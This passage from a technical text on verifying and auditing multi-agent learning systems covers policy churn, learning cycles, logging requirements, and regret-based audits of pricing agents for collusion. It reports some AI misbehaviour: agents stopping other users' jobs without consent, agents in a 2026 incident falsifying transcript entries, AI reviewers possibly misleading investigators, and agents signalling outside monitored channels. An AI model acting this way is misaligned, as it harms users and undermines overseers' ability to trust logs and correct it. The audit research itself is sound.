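The transfer bound that Farooq and Iqbal use to compare decision trees with networks also applies to a team before and after an update. The failure probability can rise by at most H·ε, where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is now the share of steps at which the updated team would choose a different joint action. If updates change 0.1% of decisions over 200 steps, H·ε is 0.2, so a proved collision probability of 0.3% could rise to as much as 20.3%. This worst case assumes that every run with a changed decision ends in a collision. Most changed decisions are probably harmless, but the old proof cannot establish that. It still guarantees the drones' 1% limit only if no more than about one joint decision in 29,000 changes.

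Real updates can change far more. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested two learning programs on 15 Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one program and 6% for the other. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed it in about 5% of states. The researchers also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one.

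*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how updating a network on a small batch of experience also changes its outputs in states outside that batch. Schaul and colleagues studied single agents that prefer the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the estimates could reverse a close decision. Teams whose action probabilities shift gradually may change less, but a flat reward curve is still no evidence that a policy has stopped changing.

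### Steady averages and changing policies

When several agents learn, their policies may never settle. In the game of matching pennies, agents A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Let p be the probability that A shows heads and q the probability that B does. In a standard model of learning called replicator dynamics, each agent shifts towards the option that currently wins more often:

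dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2),  dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p).

If B mostly shows heads, A shifts towards heads. B then shifts towards tails, A follows, and the chase continues. Under these equations, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes, so the agents circle the equilibrium at p = q = 0.5 without getting closer to it. If they start at p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, one cycle passes through these four checkpoints:

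| Checkpoint | A shows heads | B shows heads | A's win rate against B | A's win rate against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The requirement "A wins at least 40% of rounds against any opponent" is true at checkpoint 1 but false at checkpoint 2, even though A's win rate against B is the same at both. Over a whole cycle, each agent shows heads half the time and A wins half the rounds, so long-run averages look steady.

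*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes this circling in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, whenever the equilibrium uses every action. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that, under a broad family of learning rules, almost every path in such a game keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began.

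Those proofs assume that learning is continuous. Real algorithms move in steps, which can push the agents further from equilibrium. In a similar game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two players follow their gradients, and their distance from equilibrium grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in 50 steps. If one player anticipates the other's next step, the distance shrinks to 0.502. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that other modified methods also make the policies themselves settle in zero-sum games. A developer who plans to verify a competing team has a reason to prefer such a method.

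Another option is to deploy the average policy. This is simple when a policy is a small table but harder in practical applications, as *The Harder Path* (2026) notes. Averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behaviour. An operator could instead store many checkpoints and draw one at random for each round, but would then have to check all of them.

If the game itself changes, even the average policy may not approach an equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves this for games that change in a repeating cycle. In the two-player case, the players' average payoffs still converge, so steady average rewards are weak evidence that the agents' behaviour is steady.

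### Which results survive which change

| Evidence | The agents update | The mix of agents changes | The environment shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Still holds | Holds if the model includes the newcomers and they obey the shield | Holds while the model is accurate |
| Worst-case proof about one fixed agent | Holds if only the other agents update | Holds if the model allows for the newcomers | Holds while the model is accurate |
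| Model checking of a fixed team | Needs repeating | Needs repeating | Holds while the model is accurate |
| Test of a fixed team | Needs repeating | Needs repeating | Needs repeating if starting states or conditions differ |

Adalat and colleagues certify each contract's safety only once, but their estimates of how much reward it earns go out of date as the agents learn. After every block of episodes, their program therefore reduces the weight of all earlier reward results by a constant factor. Moving the launch pad can still invalidate the safety proof, even if no policy changes, because the proof covers only certified starting states.

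### Behaviour that nobody listed

Even a shield that never goes out of date enforces only the requirements that someone wrote down. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained two agents to collect apples on a small grid. Each agent could also fire a beam, which earned no reward but removed the other agent from the game for a while. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce. A developer who had watched them only when apples were plentiful would have had little reason to write a rule about the beam. Similarly, pricing agents can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

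Two studies from late 2026 found unexpected group behaviour in teams of language-model agents. The agents ran on finished models and were not trained together, so the results concern changes in the mix of agents rather than continued learning.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine agents running the same model, one manager and eight programmers. Both were asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, because catching the required 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

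With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 1 to 5 points for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Safety tests of a single agent therefore do not predict how a team will behave, and neither do team tests on a different task. A team also needs new tests when its model changes.

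Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice missed cases or fix the problem. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This may overstate their importance, because the language model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's final result, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

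Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file.

In the second study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user. The study compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Teams of different sizes faced different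 scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A requirement on the total value of completed jobs would therefore not detect this behaviour, and training agents to maximise that value could encourage it.

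The remedies did not carry over from one setting to another. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget. When agents placed group orders, 47% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded if only a lead could check out, but 46% succeeded when rerun with no change. The main problem with group orders seems to have been that agents ordered before reading their messages. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed runs succeeded.

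### Keeping results current

**Freezing the policies** preserves results about the frozen agents themselves, but those agents can no longer improve or adapt. Other agents can still change. If A froze at checkpoint 2 in matching pennies, B could learn to win 90% of rounds. The attackers that beat KataGo also trained against frozen copies of it.

An operator can reduce this problem by deploying a frozen copy of an agent while another copy keeps learning. In Schaul and colleagues' Atari tests, agents that acted using a copy refreshed at least every 1,000 updates or so kept most of the exploration benefit of constant change. Refreshing the copy only about every 7,500 updates sometimes lowered scores.

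The operator has to verify each new copy again before putting it into use. Farooq and Iqbal consider their check practical to run nightly even with seven drones, when it takes almost four hours. New networks also require new decision trees, calibration runs and simulations. If only the starting positions change, the operator can keep the trees and rerun the model checker.

The simplest rule is to repeat the check after any change to the networks, the team or the operating conditions. To skip trivial updates, an operator could replay recorded runs of the verified team through the new networks and measure ε. For the five drones, the rule of three requires about 86,000 independent joint decisions with no differences to show that the old proof still keeps them under 1%. If the drones' updates change as many decisions as the updates in the Atari tests, almost none will pass. The operator also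 has to compare each new version with the last verified one rather than the previous one, because a hundred updates that each change 0.001% of decisions can add up to 0.1%.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) instead certifies a whole region of network parameters in advance, so learning can continue inside that region without a new proof. Useful updates may lie outside the region, though, and the simplest way of calculating it gives smaller regions for deeper networks. For a team, the certificate would also have to cover every combination of the agents' permitted updates.

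**Monitoring for drift** can catch changes in other agents and the environment, but counting accidents is slow. Suppose an alarm sounds if five or more runs in a batch of 500 end in a collision. At a collision rate of 0.3%, about 2% of batches set off a false alarm. If the rate rises to 1%, the alarm still misses the change in 44% of batches, even though each batch contains five collisions on average. Near misses and changes in the agents' actions can give earlier warning. Rewards are less reliable, because Schaul and colleagues found large policy changes while scores were flat. Averages over long periods would hide the cycle in matching pennies.

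**Staged releases** limit the damage from a bad update. The Nashville developers, for example, ran their policy on live traffic data before it controlled any signs. This kind of trial cannot show how drivers or other agents will respond to the new policy, because the old one is still in control. A small first release can also miss problems that appear only in larger groups, such as the fall in participation among language-model agents.

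Updating a team one agent at a time creates mixed teams that nobody has tested. A team of five drones, for example, goes through four mixed teams before all five run the new version. Mixed teams can perform very badly, as the mixed pairs in the salad-making game did. Switching the whole team at once, between runs, avoids this problem.

**Limiting who may join** protects results that depend on the mix of agents. An operator could cap the drone team at eight, because with nine drones the union bound exceeds the 1% limit. It can enforce this cap in its own warehouse but not on a public road. Approving agents one by one is not enough, because every member of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams ran a model that had behaved more safely alone. Approval should also lapse when an agent's policy changes, so the operator needs to know which version of each agent is running.

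## Keeping records that an auditor can use

To reconstruct a collision between two drones, an investigator needs to know which version of its policy each drone was running, what it observed, what action it chose and whether a shield changed that action. An operator that did not record this information at the time usually cannot recover it later.

### What a log has to contain

| Record | Question that needs it |
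|---|---|
| Observations, as each agent received them | Did the agent choose badly, or did it respond sensibly to a faulty reading? |
| The chosen action and the probability of every available action | Was the choice typical of the policy or a rare draw? |
| Messages, as sent and as received | Did a warning reach the teammate? |
| Policy version | Is this the policy that passed the safety checks? |
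| Random seeds | Does an exact rerun lead to the same accident? |
| Shield interventions | Did the policy choose the safe action, or did the shield replace an unsafe one? |
| Deploying organisation | Who has to explain this agent's behaviour? |
| Time, on a clock that all agents share | Which agent acted first? |

Action probabilities are easy to leave out of a log, but an auditor who has them needs much less data. Suppose a robot enters the doorway in 20 of 100 logged meetings. From the actions alone, the auditor can only estimate that its probability of entering is about 13% to 29%. A logged probability gives the exact figure for each meeting. The auditor could also recompute it from the observations, but only if the owner hands over the network. If the policy has memory, the auditor also needs every observation since the start of the episode, or a copy of the hidden state.

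A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. With the seeds, an auditor can rerun a simulation exactly. An auditor cannot make drivers on a real road repeat what they did, and can only feed the recorded observations back through the policies.

For the Nashville speed signs, these records take little space. Each sign observes five numbers and has five possible actions, so the observations and probabilities take 40 bytes at 4 bytes per number. The time, sign number, policy version, random seed, chosen and displayed speeds, and codes for any mask or correction add about 26 bytes. A 32-byte fingerprint to reveal tampering brings the record to 98 bytes. The 67 signs together produce 192,960 records a day, or 19 megabytes, which adds up to about 7 gigabytes a year. The operator needs to store the network only once per version.

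If 100 robots each record 30 greyscale camera images a second (640 by 480 pixels), they produce about 80 terabytes a day before compression. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, keeps records small by storing a hash, or short fingerprint, of each observation and action. A hash can show whether a saved observation has changed, but nobody can reconstruct the observation from it, so the originals must still be kept somewhere. Alqithami puts the log for 100 agents over a million steps at about 492 megabytes, but at the stated 40 bytes per record, one record per agent and step would take 4 gigabytes.

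### Detecting changes to the log

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it,

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ recordₜ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing one record therefore changes every later fingerprint. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a checker caught a change to a single reward at once. That was an easy test, because the chain had not been recalculated after the change. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate it. To prevent this, someone else has to hold copies of the fingerprints. In Alqithami's design, the servers sign a fingerprint of the log every 256 steps and send it back to the agents.

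A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If a frozen sensor wrongly reports free-flowing traffic, the chain preserves the error.

### Why auditability is several properties

*Auditability Is Not One Property* tests six properties on two standard control tasks. In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-part pendulum and loses a point per step, up to 500. Eight agents learned each task separately and never interacted, so the results concern methods of auditing rather than teams. The six properties are:

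- **Trace integrity:** nobody has altered the log, and rerunning its actions in the simulator gives the recorded results.
- **Lossless coding:** a compressed log decodes to exactly the original.
- **Rule coverage:** rules extracted from the log apply in most new situations.
- **Behavioural agreement:** two policies choose the same action in new states.
- **Composition quality:** a policy assembled from several agents' rules performs well.
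- **Value-model reliability:** estimates of future reward are accurate enough to choose actions by.

All 2.9 million steps replayed in the integrity test matched the logs, though only on one hardware set-up. Agents trained with and without the recorder ended up with identical networks, so recording did not affect training. The special compression method lost no data, but it produced larger files than an ordinary compression program.

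The method extracts rules by dividing the values of each observed variable into four ranges, which gives 256 possible situations in CartPole. It records the rule "in situation c, take action a" if the agent took that action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. Rule overlap is the number of rules two agents share, divided by the number of different rules they have between them. It averaged 0.56 in CartPole and 0.10 in Acrobot.

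Agents with high overlap could still behave differently. One pair of CartPole agents had an overlap of 0.58 and the same action for all 77 situations that both sets of rules covered. Yet in 10,000 new states they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what they would by chance with two actions. The ranges may be too coarse, so two agents can share a rule for a situation but act differently within it. The two measurements also differ in that the rules summarise actions from the whole of training, while the agreement test used the finished policies.

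This is good evidence that overlap can be misleading, but it comes from one pair out of 28. The two agents also differed greatly in skill, since one kept the pole up for all 500 steps and the other for about 131.

Composition combines the eight sets of rules into one policy. In each situation, the policy follows the matching rule with the highest confidence, meaning the one its agent followed most consistently. If no rule matches, it uses the agents' networks. In CartPole, the combined policy lasted 206 steps on average, compared with 164 for the agent with the best training score. However, four of the eight agents lasted the full 500 steps on their own.

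A description of an agent's behaviour can be badly wrong if the log does not record how the agent turned probabilities into actions. In the Acrobot result, the rules came from training, when agents sampled their actions from their probabilities, but the finished agents always took their most probable action. With these rules, the combined policy scored −443, while picking at random among the matching rules scored −187. With rules rebuilt from the most probable actions, the combined policy scored −142 and random picking scored −234.

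Estimates of future reward did worst. In CartPole they hardly varied from state to state, and a policy that relied on them kept the pole up for only nine steps. Averaging the six results would hide these failures, because the perfect result for trace integrity would raise the average.

### What audits buy for their cost

Logging and checking cost money, so an operator has to decide what to check. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies this choice for a single learning agent. In that paper, "audit" has the narrower meaning of paying to see one hidden event within an episode. The alternative is a verified outcome, which shows only whether the final decision was right.

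In the main tasks, the agent sees a series of early signals, each +1 or −1. There are k hidden events, each depending on a different signal, and the right decision depends on the product of all k events. Let μ be the strength of the link between a signal and its event. With μ = 0.6, they match 80% of the time. The outcome is linked to the product of the signals with strength only μᵏ, so the number of episodes needed grows with 1/μ² for audits of individual events and 1/μ²ᵏ for outcomes. For four events and μ = 0.6, these factors are about 2.8 and 60.

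An episode costs 0.01, an audit 0.1 and a verified outcome 1. The table shows the median number of episodes and cost needed to prove that the agent has found the best policy, with 32 signals and μ = 0.6.

| Hidden events | Evidence | Episodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits | 478 | 54 |
| 1 | Outcomes only | 477 | 482 |
| 4 | Audits | 598 | 246 |
| 4 | Outcomes only | 21,176 | 21,388 |

With one event, the audit method is cheaper than learning from outcomes alone only because an audit is priced below a verified outcome. With four events, learning from outcomes alone costs 87 times as much as the audit method, which would remain cheaper until an audit cost about nine times as much as a verified outcome. The audit method still needs one verified outcome to establish which decision the events favour.

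Wang also trained neural networks with the same evidence budget. In four simulated corridor tasks with several hidden events, agents trained with audits came within 0.07 of the best possible success rate, while agents trained on outcomes alone fell short of it by 0.25 to 0.32. In a grid task where the agent also had to find the signals, audits did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

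For a team, this suggests checking intermediate events, such as whether a sensor worked or a message arrived, as well as counting crashes. The 87-fold saving is unlikely to carry over to other tasks. These tasks are close to the worst case for learning from outcomes, because no signal on its own carries any information about the outcome.

### Readable policies and messages

An auditor may have a complete log and still not understand why an agent acted as it did. Decision trees help explain single decisions, because each path through a tree is a list of conditions. The trees from the drone study have about 1,800 conditions each, so explaining one decision takes about 11 of them if the tree is well balanced. But to learn why two drones chose the same target, an auditor has to follow both trees, and the messages between the drones, over many steps.

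In 2022, Stephanie Milani and colleagues developed MAVIPER, a method that builds the decision trees for a team of agents together, so that each tree accounts for what the other agents are likely to do. It performed well in three small simulated tasks. These results show that agents following trees can coordinate, but not that people can predict a team's behaviour by reading its trees.

Messages from a fixed list of codes are easier to log and count than lists of continuous numbers. But to find out what a code does, an auditor has to change it and see whether the receiver acts differently. *Auditability Is Not One Property* does this in a game where one agent sees a label and another must identify it from a message. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message and 50.3% with a shuffled one. Replacing only the message changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998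 on average.

This is strong evidence that the messages controlled the receiver's choice, but the agents could not do well in this game without them. In an earlier version, both agents could do best by always taking the same action, and the messages carried no information. Even when an auditor can read every code, agents may convey further information through their movements, their timing or their choice between codes with the same meaning.

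Other methods inspect the network itself. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a fact from the numbers in a network's memory. Wang fitted such probes on 4,096 episodes and tested them on 4,096 others. In the agents trained with audits, the probes could recover the combination of signals that determined the right decision. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it. To establish that the agent does, an auditor has to alter the memory and see whether the action changes. These probes also examined one agent at a time, so they do not explain how one agent's memory affects a teammate's actions.

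### An audit of about 1,200 agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what auditing a large group of agents involves in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 security incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. The agents were separate runs of language models in a cybersecurity evaluation, not a multi-agent training system, and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

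Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had a separate store of more than 70,000 messages and files, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. From these records they established which models took part, the order of the main events, and much of who communicated with whom.

Because the two records were separate, the investigators could check for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' message activity. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim than the 95% figure, because even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, up to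 3% of the relevant messages could still have come from agents outside the dataset, by the rule of three.

Several limits correspond to items in the table at the start of this section:

- **Policy version:** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents. The investigators could not run it, so they could not test how it would have behaved under other conditions.
- **Time:** the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated when each action took place and checked their method against 20 exact times.
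- **Actions:** more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases found were small and obvious, but an automated search missed some, so the true share may be higher.

A hash chain would not have exposed entries that were false from the start. Exposing those requires a recorder outside the agents' control that logs what each machine did.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often interpreted the behaviour they were reviewing charitably. METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the investigators. A different model, or a second analysis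 by a separate team, would have been a useful check.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, six of them similar to ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Before the report appeared, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

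### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A system like Nashville's on a European motorway would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic. The Act does not specifically require action probabilities or random seeds, so a log that complies could still lack the information needed to answer several questions in the table.

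The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. An operator should confirm which date now applies to its type of system.

Some sectors have had logging rules for longer. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it makes an emergency manoeuvre. If two such cars collide, each car's record covers its own system's events but not why the other car acted as it did.

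The AI Act has a similar gap. Its duty to keep logs covers a whole team if one operator runs the team as a single system. But when two companies' systems interact, each company keeps its own logs, and the Act does not require a shared clock or common message numbers that would let an auditor match them. The technical documentation must describe how a system interacts with other AI systems, but this describes the design, not what happened. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government about language-model agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

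Record-keeping rules in financial markets come closer to covering interactions. EU rules require trading venues to keep records of the orders they receive, including which algorithm was responsible, and require venues and their members to synchronise their clocks. A regulator can therefore put orders from competing firms' programs in sequence. The records show what each program did, but not the observations or probabilities behind its choices. Operators sharing a road or warehouse would have to agree on common clocks and identifiers themselves.

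## Auditing pricing agents for collusion

If two competing shops let learning agents set their prices and the prices rise, an auditor with complete logs still has to decide whether the agents are colluding. The shops may never have agreed on anything. No specification states the right price, but economists can compare the agents' prices with the competitive price, which results when each seller chooses its most profitable price given the others' prices in a single round. This benchmark makes pricing a good case for following one audit from start to finish.

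### Whether pricing agents learn to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values and updates one entry after each round. The agents could not communicate and were not told to collude. They usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one agent cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

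Calvano and colleagues interpret the price cuts as punishment. This matters because they define collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. High prices alone could also come from agents that have failed to learn what is most profitable.

In the 2022 working paper *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued that a close look at Q-learning gives "no immediate reason for alarm". In the journal version, they accept that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but say it takes too long to matter to a firm. If prices change every hour, a million rounds of learning take 114 years.

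*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, October 2026) used a newer algorithm whose neural networks apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. The algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices are set hourly. In 36% of simulations, the agents had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents and then froze their policies. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. Three further tests count against that theory:

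- When one agent raised its price instead of cutting it, the other usually still responded with a price cut.
- A seller that planned ahead could exploit its partner's fixed policy and earn 17.5% more on average, so the supposed punishment did not deter the most profitable deviations.
- When agents played partners from other training runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the agents had stopped exploring and never tried profitable deviations. Their main simulations differ from the original ones in how long training lasts and how often it restarts. In five pairs trained under the original rules, the best deviation still gained 10.4%.

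The high prices are therefore well established in simulation, but their explanation is disputed. Frick's 36% figure does not settle the dispute because it concerns one-round price cuts, the same check that the other study found too weak. Frick also cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. That pattern is consistent with collusion, but it does not show what the software had learned.

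Differences between agents may make collusion harder. In a model of pricing by language-model agents, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain if one agent values future profit less than the other, because the impatient agent gains more from undercutting.

### A test based on missed profit

An auditor can avoid the dispute about punishment by asking the simpler question of whether the seller could have earned more, given what its competitors charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) bases an audit on this question. A seller passes if, for some plausible cost, its prices were close to the best responses to the market.

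Let c be the seller's cost per unit and xₜ(p) the probability of a sale at price p in round t, with competitors' prices held at their actual values. The seller's expected profit is then uₜ(p) = (p − c) · xₜ(p). A remapping σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is the average gain from the best remapping over T rounds:

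R(c) = max (1/T) Σₜ E[uₜ(σ(p)) − uₜ(p)],

where the maximum is over all remappings and E averages over the prices the agent might have drawn in round t. External regret is a weaker measure that compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout.

The auditor usually knows only a range that must contain the seller's cost. The plausible regret is the smallest value of R(c) over that range, so the audit uses the cost most favorable to the seller.

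The test allows prices to move together for legitimate reasons. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, even though each is still responding well to the market. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, in which no seller can gain by departing from its assigned price.

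The regret test's formula leaves out, by design, how competitors would react to a different price. In the simulations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a one-round undercut gained 0.035 at first, roughly a tenth of a round's profit, and then lost 0.208 as prices fell. A far-sighted seller would not make that cut, but the test counts the initial gain as missed profit. It therefore flags high prices whether a threat of punishment sustains them or the agents have failed to find a better price.

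### Why the comparison needs more than one fixed price

Hartline and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of regret with an example of two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each seller's product at a random number between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both prices are higher than the buyer's values. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers can earn more in total by colluding at about 0.60 and 0.66.

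Now suppose seller 1 can recognise low-value buyers, who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. The table gives seller 1's average profit per round, calculated from these assumptions.

| Seller 1's prices | From low-value buyers | From other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66 (actual) | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone (best single price) | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
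| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 and 0.52 (best remapping) | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned the seller more, so the seller has no external regret and passes the weaker test. The gain from selling cheaply to low-value buyers hides the profit the seller gives up by not undercutting seller 2. Calibrated regret evaluates the two prices separately. Replacing 0.66 with 0.60 raises profit by 0.013, and replacing it with 0.52 raises profit by 0.019, which is the seller's calibrated regret.

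### Estimating sales at prices the seller did not charge

The log shows whether a buyer bought at the price the seller charged, but regret also depends on what would have happened at other prices. If the agent chooses its prices at random with known probabilities, the auditor can estimate this. In each round, the estimated demand at price p is

x̃ₜ(p) = xₜ(p) / πₜ(p) if the seller charged p, and 0 otherwise,

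where πₜ(p) is the logged probability of charging p. Suppose a seller charges 0.60 in a tenth of rounds and 34% of buyers accept that price. Each sale at 0.60 counts as ten, so the estimate averages 0.1 × 0.34 × 10 = 0.34, the correct value. But if the seller charges a price only once in a thousand rounds, each sale counts as a thousand, and the estimate is very noisy.

The full audit has five steps:

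1. Collect the price probabilities, actual prices and sales for every round. The auditor also needs assurance that the agent really drew its prices from the logged probabilities, which cryptography can provide.
2. Estimate demand at every price with the formula above.
3. For each price the seller charged, find the replacement that would have earned the most, and add up the gains. With ten prices, this takes 100 comparisons instead of a search through ten billion remappings.
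4. Repeat the calculation across the permitted range of costs and keep the lowest regret.
5. Add a margin for sampling error, and pass the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator is willing to accept.

A seller with a true regret of at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one with a plausible regret of at least 2r fails with the same probability. This holds if the number of rounds is at least

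T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest price and π the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates this result and recommends that regulators require low swap regret.

With ten prices up to 1, r = 0.005, 95% confidence and each price tried at least 1% of the time, T is about 680 billion rounds. A seller that set a new price every second would need more than 21,000 years. The formula gives a sufficient number of rounds, so a better analysis might show that far fewer are enough.

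Trying prices at random also costs the seller money. If a seller picks each of ten prices at random 1% of the time, a tenth of all its prices are random. Suppose seller 1 otherwise charges the competitive price of 0.50 while seller 2 charges 0.55. With prices in steps of 0.1, the random prices cost seller 1 about 0.007 per round, which is more than r, so even this honest seller isn't guaranteed to pass. Halving the share of random prices halves the cost but roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

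### The 2025 refinement

The original audit requires the seller to try every possible price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. When a seller leaves out a price, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the data. Since demand does not rise with price, this is the demand at the next lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought.

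This helps a seller only with prices that could not have earned more even if every buyer had bought. A seller with a cost of 0.1 that earns 0.16 per round by charging 0.50 can safely leave out 0.25, which would have earned at most 0.15. If it leaves out every price below 0.50, however, the auditor has to assume that every buyer would have bought at 0.45. That would have earned 0.35, so the seller appears to have a regret of 0.19.

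The paper also strengthens the case against auditing with external regret. Even when neither seller has private information about buyers, one seller can lead another that uses a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices, while both keep their external regret close to zero. A manipulator can also exploit a seller with low calibrated regret, but the manipulator's own calibrated regret then stays high, so a regulator has to audit every seller in the market.

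The audit's most serious weakness is that its result depends on the range of costs the auditor permits. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 in 100 runs of a million rounds each. The sellers usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a regret threshold of 0.006, the auditor would catch seller 1 if the auditor knew the seller's cost was close to 0.1, but would clear it if the permitted range extended to 0.30.

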